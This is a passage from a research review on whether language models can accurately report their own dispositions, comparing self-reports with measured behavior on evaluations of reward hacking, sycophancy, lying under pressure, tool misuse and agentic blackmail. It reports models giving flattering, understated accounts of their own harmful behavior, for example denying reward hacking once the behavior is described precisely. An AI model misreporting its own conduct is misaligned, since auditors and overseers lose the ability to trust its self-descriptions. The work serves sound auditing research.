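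Contreras's study tests only how models rank, because a questionnaire score of 2 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of behavior. For example, all 25 models scored below 2 on deference. If they were all equally unlikely to defer, their self-descriptions would be accurate but would still have a near-zero correlation with human ratings.

### When correcting for noise misleads

Dividing a correlation by its ceiling estimates what researchers would find with unlimited repeats of the same test. Errors in the reliability estimates carry over into the result. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives an example with an observed correlation of 0.6, two reliabilities of 0.5 and samples of 100. The corrected correlation is 1.2, which is impossible. A common method treats the reliabilities as exactly known and gives a 95% interval from 0.95 to 1. Allowing for uncertainty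 in the reliabilities, with five items per scale, lowers the start of the interval to 0.84.

The uncertainty is larger in Contreras's study. The human ratings of verbosity had an estimated reliability of 0.31, but with only 25 models, that estimate could easily be off by 0.2. A reliability of 0.5 would lower the corrected correlation from 0.71 to 0.57, while a reliability of 0.2 would raise it to 0.90.

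If the reliability estimate is too low, correcting a correlation for noise inflates it too much. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared correlations between questionnaire scales in people and in language models, after correcting the human ones for noise. When it used 16 short subscales, the estimated reliabilities were too low, so the correction inflated the human correlations too much and made the models' correlations look weaker.

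Kocielnik and colleagues' results for risk-taking could lead to a similar mistake. Self-reports correlated with behavior at only 0.12 when the two were measured in separate conversations. Self-reports correlated at 0.23 between the same-conversation and separate-conversation tests, and behavior correlated at 0.41. If researchers used 0.23 and 0.41 as reliabilities, the ceiling would be 0.31 and the corrected correlation 0.39. But moving the questionnaire changes the setting, so some of the disagreement between the tests is probably a real change in behavior. Reliabilities from repeats of the separate-conversation test would be better for the correction, and would probably give a corrected correlation below 0.39.

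The formula also assumes that the errors in the self-report and in the measured behavior are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) describes how an error shared by two measurements affects their correlation in laboratory data, for example when a technician prepares a sample badly before measuring two substances in it. If two quantities are unrelated but both measurements contain a shared error with half the variance of each quantity, the measurements will correlate at 0.33. The habit of choosing option B in both the behavioral test and the self-report, as in the earlier example, is a shared error. Dividing by the ceiling would then raise a correlation that is already too high.

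Correcting the correlation can't reveal or remove bias either. If a model always reports a rate 19 points below the true one, the correlation is the same as it would be without the bias.

Correcting for noise also doesn't help if researchers tested the wrong situations. With enough trials, they could measure how often a model gives way on exam questions almost perfectly, and the ceiling on the correlation would be close to 1. But the corrected correlation would still not show whether the model's self-report describes how it handles business advice. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes a similar dispute about intelligence tests. Some researchers correct the correlation between test scores and job performance for noise, and interpret the result as the true relationship between intelligence and performance. The psychometricians Borsboom and Mellenbergh object that this interpretation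 assumes the test measures intelligence, which is what the correlation is supposed to prove.

The right correction also depends on how people will use the self-report. Researchers who want to know whether a model has any stable knowledge of its behavior can correct for noise in both the self-report and the measured behavior. An auditor who plans to ask the model once and rely on the answer should correct only for noise in the behavior, because the randomness of a single answer limits its usefulness. If the true correlation is 0.6 and a single answer has a reliability of 0.5, that answer will correlate with the model's true rates at 0.42.

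## Telling self-knowledge from general knowledge about AI assistants

A self-report can be accurate even if the model has no information specific to itself, because a description of a typical AI assistant fits most assistants. But the same description would mislead an auditor about an unusual model, such as one that keeps its answers when challenged on philosophy and abandons them when challenged on arithmetic, if most models do the opposite.

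Atkinson and colleagues found that, before they trained any preferences into their Qwen models, all but the smallest model reported preferences that matched its choices better than chance. They suspect that the models used common sense both to make the choices and to describe them.

How well a general description can do depends on how alike models are. Let a model's true rate in each condition be $g + d$, where $g$ is the part it shares with other models and $d$ is the part specific to it. If the two parts are unrelated, a report that contains only $g$ correlates with the true rates at

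$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g)+\operatorname{Var}(d)}}$$

If 80% of the variation in a model's behavior is shared with other assistants, a perfect description of the typical assistant would correlate with that model's behavior at 0.89. A researcher who saw only that correlation might credit the model with excellent self-knowledge.

### Controls for general knowledge

To find out how much of a match comes from $g$, researchers can compare the self-report with predictions that aren't about the model under test. Blandfort and Pawar used three:

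- **Cross-model mean.** They averaged the measured behavior of the other models in each condition. If other assistants give way 40% of the time in philosophy and 10% in arithmetic, those are the predictions.
- **Generic-agent question.** They gave the model the same information but asked about "capable AI agents in general".
- **Other models' answers.** They asked the other models about themselves, and used the average answer to predict the model under test.

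The cross-model mean has an advantage over any self-report, because it uses measurements from the very conditions it predicts. Blandfort and Pawar therefore don't require a self-report to beat it. They ask whether the self-report adds anything to it, which they measure with a partial correlation:

$$r_{SB\cdot M} = \frac{r_{SB} - r_{SM}\,r_{BM}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SM}^2)(1-r_{BM}^2)}}$$

Here $S$ is the self-report, $B$ is the measured behavior and $M$ is the cross-model mean. Suppose the self-report correlates at 0.5 with behavior and at 0.6 with the cross-model mean, and the mean correlates at 0.7 with behavior. The partial correlation between self-report and behavior, controlling for the mean, is 0.14, so most of the report's apparent accuracy came from what models have in common.

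### Nine evaluations and the model-specific share

Blandfort and Pawar applied these controls to nine evaluations and 12 model entries. Six entries were small or mid-size models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning. They compared 15 methods of predicting how a model's rates differ between conditions. They chose the prompts using some of the conditions, wrote down 13 expected outcomes, and then scored every method once on the remaining conditions. Nine of the expected outcomes occurred, one occurred in part, and three did not.

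For each evaluation, they estimated how much of a model's behavior there was for it alone to know. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between its measured rates and the cross-model mean, and $c$ is the noise ceiling, the model-specific share is

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Dividing the correlation by the ceiling keeps measurement noise from counting as individuality. The share is about 0.05 when the correlation is 0.83 and the ceiling is 0.85, and about 0.94 when the correlation is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.8.

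The table shows these shares and the average correlation between measured behavior and three kinds of prediction. For both kinds of question, the models saw the exact test items.

| Evaluation | Behavior measured | Model-specific share | Asked about itself | Generic-agent question | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
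| Reward hacking | Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer after an objection | intermediate | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | intermediate | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| PropensityBench | Misusing tools under pressure | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| τ² transfer | Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
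| DiscrimEval | Treating applicants differently by demographic group | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| τ² policy | Breaking airline rules for a customer | 0.97 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or letting a person die | not given | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

A null result is stronger evidence when the share is larger. On Capability, the models find the same subjects hard, so a model that knew exactly how it differed from the others, and nothing else, would correlate with its true rates at only $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$. It would not be surprising if such a model scored no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general. On DiscrimEval, the same knowledge would give a correlation of $\sqrt{0.76} = 0.87$, so the equal scores of 0.26 on the two questions are much stronger evidence that the models lack it.

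DiscrimEval is also a fairer test than the others with large shares. Each decision takes one turn, so a model that sees the test item has all the information it needs to predict its answer. In PropensityBench and the two airline evaluations, the model sees only the opening of a long interaction. A model that knows its own habits well could still predict its behavior wrongly because it can't foresee what the customer will say.

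The shares are rough estimates. The cross-model mean correlated with rule-breaking in the airline test at 0.32 in the conditions used to choose prompts, but at −0.09 in the seven final conditions. A share of 0.97 may therefore be high partly because seven conditions were too few to show what the models have in common. Each share is also an upper limit on what a self-report could add, because models may be unable to report some of the stable differences between them.

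### Whose behavior the answers describe

Averaged over all nine evaluations, more information made the predictions better, but asking the model about itself did not.

| Information given | The model about itself | Generic-agent question | Average of other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The cross-model mean, which involves no questions, reached 0.53. With the test items shown, the self-report scored 0.03 lower than the generic-agent question (95% interval for self-report minus generic-agent, −0.10 to 0.03). The self-report is therefore unlikely to have an advantage of more than about 0.03 on these evaluations.

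The 0.35 for other models' answers overstates the evidence against self-knowledge, because it comes from an average over several models, and averaging cancels some of their individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar also ran a comparison without this advantage, scoring each model's answers against its own behavior and then against every other model's. If the answers drew on self-knowledge, they should have matched the model's own behavior more closely than that of other models. They correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and at 0.25 with the behavior of others.

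A model asked about "capable AI agents" may simply answer for itself, which would make the generic-agent question another self-report. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that the word "you" did not appear before the final question. Predictions for single-turn tasks and PropensityBench were then about equally good whether that question was about the model (0.37) or about AI assistants in general (0.38). But the test items themselves stayed the same, and reading an item may be enough to make a model start working out its own answer. In an early round, models predicted how accurate another, named model would be on exam questions, and their predictions fitted their own accuracy slightly better (0.28) than the named model's (0.21).

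A record of a model's past behavior doesn't let that model predict its own behavior any better than other models can with the same record. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured rates in other conditions, the models' predictions correlated with their behavior at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. The six smaller models each predicted about as well from their own record as from another model's, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.25. A company that wants its assistant to describe itself accurately could give it such a record, but a different model could describe the assistant from that record just as well.

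### How asking about "you" changes the level

Naming the model as the subject does change its answers, mostly by making them more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (95% interval 11 to 19). When they were shown the test items, the gap was 9 points. On Capability, where a high rate is good, models gave rates 7 points higher for themselves than for agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, so it is more exploratory than the others.

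A model tends to answer a question about its own behavior by stating a policy, such as "I would not", and giving a rate of 0%, but it apparently treats a question about AI assistants in general as a request to estimate how often something happens. In a comparison that changed only the subject of the question, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about a generic agent.

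Describing the test in more detail can strengthen a model's denial of bad behavior. One Gemini model estimated its average rate of reward hacking at 75% when given a short description, but at zero when the description explained that the behavior meant picking a wrong answer for points. Researchers who define a quantity precisely to make a self-report easier to check may therefore get an answer that looks less honest, at least for behavior that sounds bad.

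The generic-agent question does not reliably recover the true rate. From a description alone, its overestimates and underestimates came closer to cancelling out, with an average signed error of −7 points, compared with −19 for the self-report. But its average absolute error was 27 points, compared with 25. On reward hacking, it overstated the rate by 31 points on average. Blandfort and Pawar also found that the two questions ranked the conditions differently, so subtracting a fixed amount from one would not give the other.

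### Substitute scenarios

If asking works badly, researchers might instead observe the model in similar situations. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write 25 short scenarios from each condition's description, and usually ran every model on each scenario twice. The behavior they measured this way correlated with the original rates at only 0.14. Showing GPT-5.5 ten of the original items did not help, as the correlation was then 0.11.

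The exception was the set of scenarios about blackmail, leaks and letting a person die. The substitutes for these reached a correlation of 0.56, but only 0.27 when GPT-5.5 was given the original items. It copied their email inbox format but did not reproduce the pressure that had led models to the harmful choice. When it worked from the description, it wrote scenarios that went straight to the decision.

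This weak result also makes a score of 0.04 for a direct self-report from a description less damaging than it would be if a score near 1 had been possible. A model could know exactly how it behaves in situations that fit the description and still give a report that matches the benchmark poorly, if it behaves differently on the benchmark's own items, as the 0.14 suggests it does.

Two results count against excusing the self-reports entirely. The generic-agent question reached 0.16 from the same descriptions, so the descriptions contained some information that the self-reports did not reflect. And if models had been accurately describing their behavior in the substitute situations, their reports should have matched that behavior better than they matched behavior on the benchmark. This was true for DiscrimEval but not for sycophancy, reward hacking or breaking airline rules.

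### How much room the results leave for self-knowledge

Blandfort and Pawar found a small signal beyond general knowledge. With the test items shown, self-reports had a partial correlation of 0.12 with behavior after accounting for the cross-model mean (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Self-reports therefore explained about 1.4% of the variation that the cross-model mean left over (0.12 squared). The correlation was positive in 52 of 87 combinations of model and evaluation, and the signal came mainly from DiscrimEval (0.15) and sycophancy (0.21).

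Even this signal may not be self-knowledge. The cross-model mean is an imperfect measure of what models share, so a model that reads the items carefully could add general information that the mean misses. A signal that disappears when the question is about a generic agent would be evidence of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar looked for such a signal by testing whether a model's answers about itself differed from its generic answers in the same conditions where its behavior differed from the cross-model mean. They found no reliable relationship.

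The study is less precise for individual models than for averages. Each evaluation had between 7 and 33 conditions per model. With 7 conditions, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% interval from about −0.75 to 0.75, and with 33, from −0.34 to 0.34. The study could therefore miss good self-knowledge that one model has in one area. The intervals for the averages may also be too narrow, because they treat every combination of model and evaluation as independent, but several entries share the same weights and all the models faced the same conditions.

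The results also depend on which other models are in the pool, because "specific to this model" means specific in comparison with those models. If researchers added a close relative of the model under test, the cross-model mean would fit the tested model better and its model-specific share would shrink, even though the model had not changed. A pool of very different models would have the opposite effect.

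Larger models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate. On four text-based evaluations, the frontier models' direct self-reports were 0.02 more accurate than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is also consistent with a modest improvement with scale.

### Predicting a single response

The best evidence that models have some private information about their behavior comes from a narrower task, in which a model predicts its own response to one particular prompt. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models, for example, to state the second character of the word they would use to continue a sentence, or whether they would choose the option that makes more money. The researchers then gave the model the prompt in a separate conversation to check its prediction.

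Models were poor at predicting their own behavior until Binder and colleagues fine-tuned them on 30,000 correct predictions. They then trained a second model on the same number of facts about the first model's behavior, to test whether it could predict the first model as well. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%.

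The trained models also estimated the probabilities of their own answers reasonably well, although Binder and colleagues had trained them only on their most likely answers. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then when asked for the second character of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time. On this animal task, Llama's predicted probabilities differed from its actual ones by 8.7 points on average, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o's predictions of Llama.

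Llama did not have this advantage when predicting whether it would change an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", which is the disposition that matters most here. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Both did better than guessing. The trained models also failed to predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

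Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model internally works out its response to the prompt and then reports the requested property of that response. This would explain why short responses are easier to predict. It would also mean that success on this task is weak evidence that a model can report how often it does something. To report how often it gives way in philosophical discussions, a model would have to work out its responses to many conversations it hasn't seen and average them.

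Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four models to test whether learning to predict single responses also makes a model better at describing its dispositions. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its direct self-reports and its measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern. So researchers can't use a model's skill at predicting single responses as evidence that it can describe its dispositions.

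### Criticisms of the single-response results

A model might predict its own behavior better than another model does simply because the other model is of a different kind. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) argues that a fair comparison needs the other model to be almost identical to the one being tested. Its experiments cover 21 open models, including some that differ only in the random seed used in training.

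"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" measured each model's preference between two sentences or words in two ways: directly, by comparing the probabilities the model gave them, and by asking it questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model has access to its own preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-copy. The study did not find this. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities better the more similar the two models were, and after accounting for this similarity, a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself.

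This criticism shows a gap in Binder and colleagues' controls but doesn't overturn their result. Song, Mahowald and Hu did not fine-tune their models to predict themselves, and Binder's models also did badly before that training. Nobody in this exchange compared a trained model with an equally trained near-copy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that models model themselves better than they model others because they can use their own learned concepts, but that this does not show they observe their own processing.

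For an auditor's purposes, comparing a model with a near-copy is a demanding test. If a copy with a different seed predicted the model as well as the model predicted itself, asking the model would still be useful to an auditor who had no such copy. The result would rule out self-knowledge unique to the model's exact weights, but the model could still know what distinguishes it from other companies' models.

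In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, models write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after being asked for a crazy sentence and "low" after being asked for a factual one, whatever the setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

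Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Binder's models may have information an outsider lacks, but deny that this is enough for introspection in a strong sense. They argue that a model can work out its answer and read off the second character through ordinary text prediction with an extra step, without having to represent that it is processing anything. They add that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. These objections matter more for theories of introspection than for checking self-reports, since an auditor can use an accurate report however the model produces it.

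Research on explanations of single decisions is also divided. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make and explain decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the errors that the predictors made without them. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had reached the same decision, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues attribute this advantage to self-knowledge, though they did not compare a model with a near-copy.

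By contrast, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a model in predicting or explaining its own behavior. A stronger Qwen model could describe a Llama model's behavior better than the Llama model could. Mayne and colleagues used different tasks, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that any such advantage depends on the task and is easy to confuse with general skill.

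Models can also improve at such predictions without any sign of an own-model advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their response. The models improved substantially, even on prompts from a source not used in training. Karvonen and colleagues don't assume that the models do this by introspection. The improvement alone can't show that they do, because the training may have taught a general skill at predicting how models react to prompts.

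### Measuring behavior again after self-report training

If models lack knowledge of their own dispositions, developers could try to train it into them. But a model's self-reports and its behavior depend on the same weights, so training the reports can also change the behavior. Suppose a model gives up 30% of its correct answers, and a developer trains it to report 30%. If the training also makes the model firmer, so that it now gives up only 15%, the reported rate is twice the current one. The report would still look perfect if the developer checked it against the rate measured before training. The same risk applies to the native decision weights in Plunkett and colleagues' study.

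Blandfort and Pawar measured this effect in four models, using the tendency to answer "yes" as the disposition. For each of 151 categories of questions about behavior, they calculated how much more often a model endorsed the behavior when doing so meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". They trained each model to state its own rates of answering "yes", then measured its behavior again. The table shows how well each model's predictions of the tendency correlated with its behavior in 40 categories left out of the training. The last column gives the average change in the tendency.

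| Model | Before training | After training, against new behavior | After training, against old behavior | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

The choice of record matters little for Gemma and DeepSeek, whose behavior hardly changed. Qwen's predictions fitted its old behavior better than its new behavior, so using the old record would have overstated its self-knowledge. Llama's behavior changed most, but its predictions fitted the new behavior better, so using the old record would have understated its accuracy. The direction of the error is therefore hard to guess in advance, and researchers can find it only by measuring the behavior again.

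Binder and colleagues noticed that their training slightly changed behavior, so they recorded Llama's responses after training it and trained GPT-4o to predict those responses. In another experiment, they deliberately changed a trained GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further questions about itself in the data. On prompts where its responses had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. Its predictions had partly followed the change in its behavior, but a researcher would have had to sample its responses again to know this.

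The controls also need repeating after training, because training can make a model more typical. After the self-report training, the correlation between Llama's direct self-reports and its measured bias on DiscrimEval rose by 0.22. But the correlation between the cross-model mean and Llama's measured bias also rose, by 0.13, although that mean involves no questions to Llama. More than half of the apparent gain could therefore have come from Llama behaving more like other models. For Gemma, the corresponding increases were 0.41 and 0.12, so more of its gain could reflect better self-knowledge. However, Gemma's self-reports did not become more accurate on sycophancy or exam questions.
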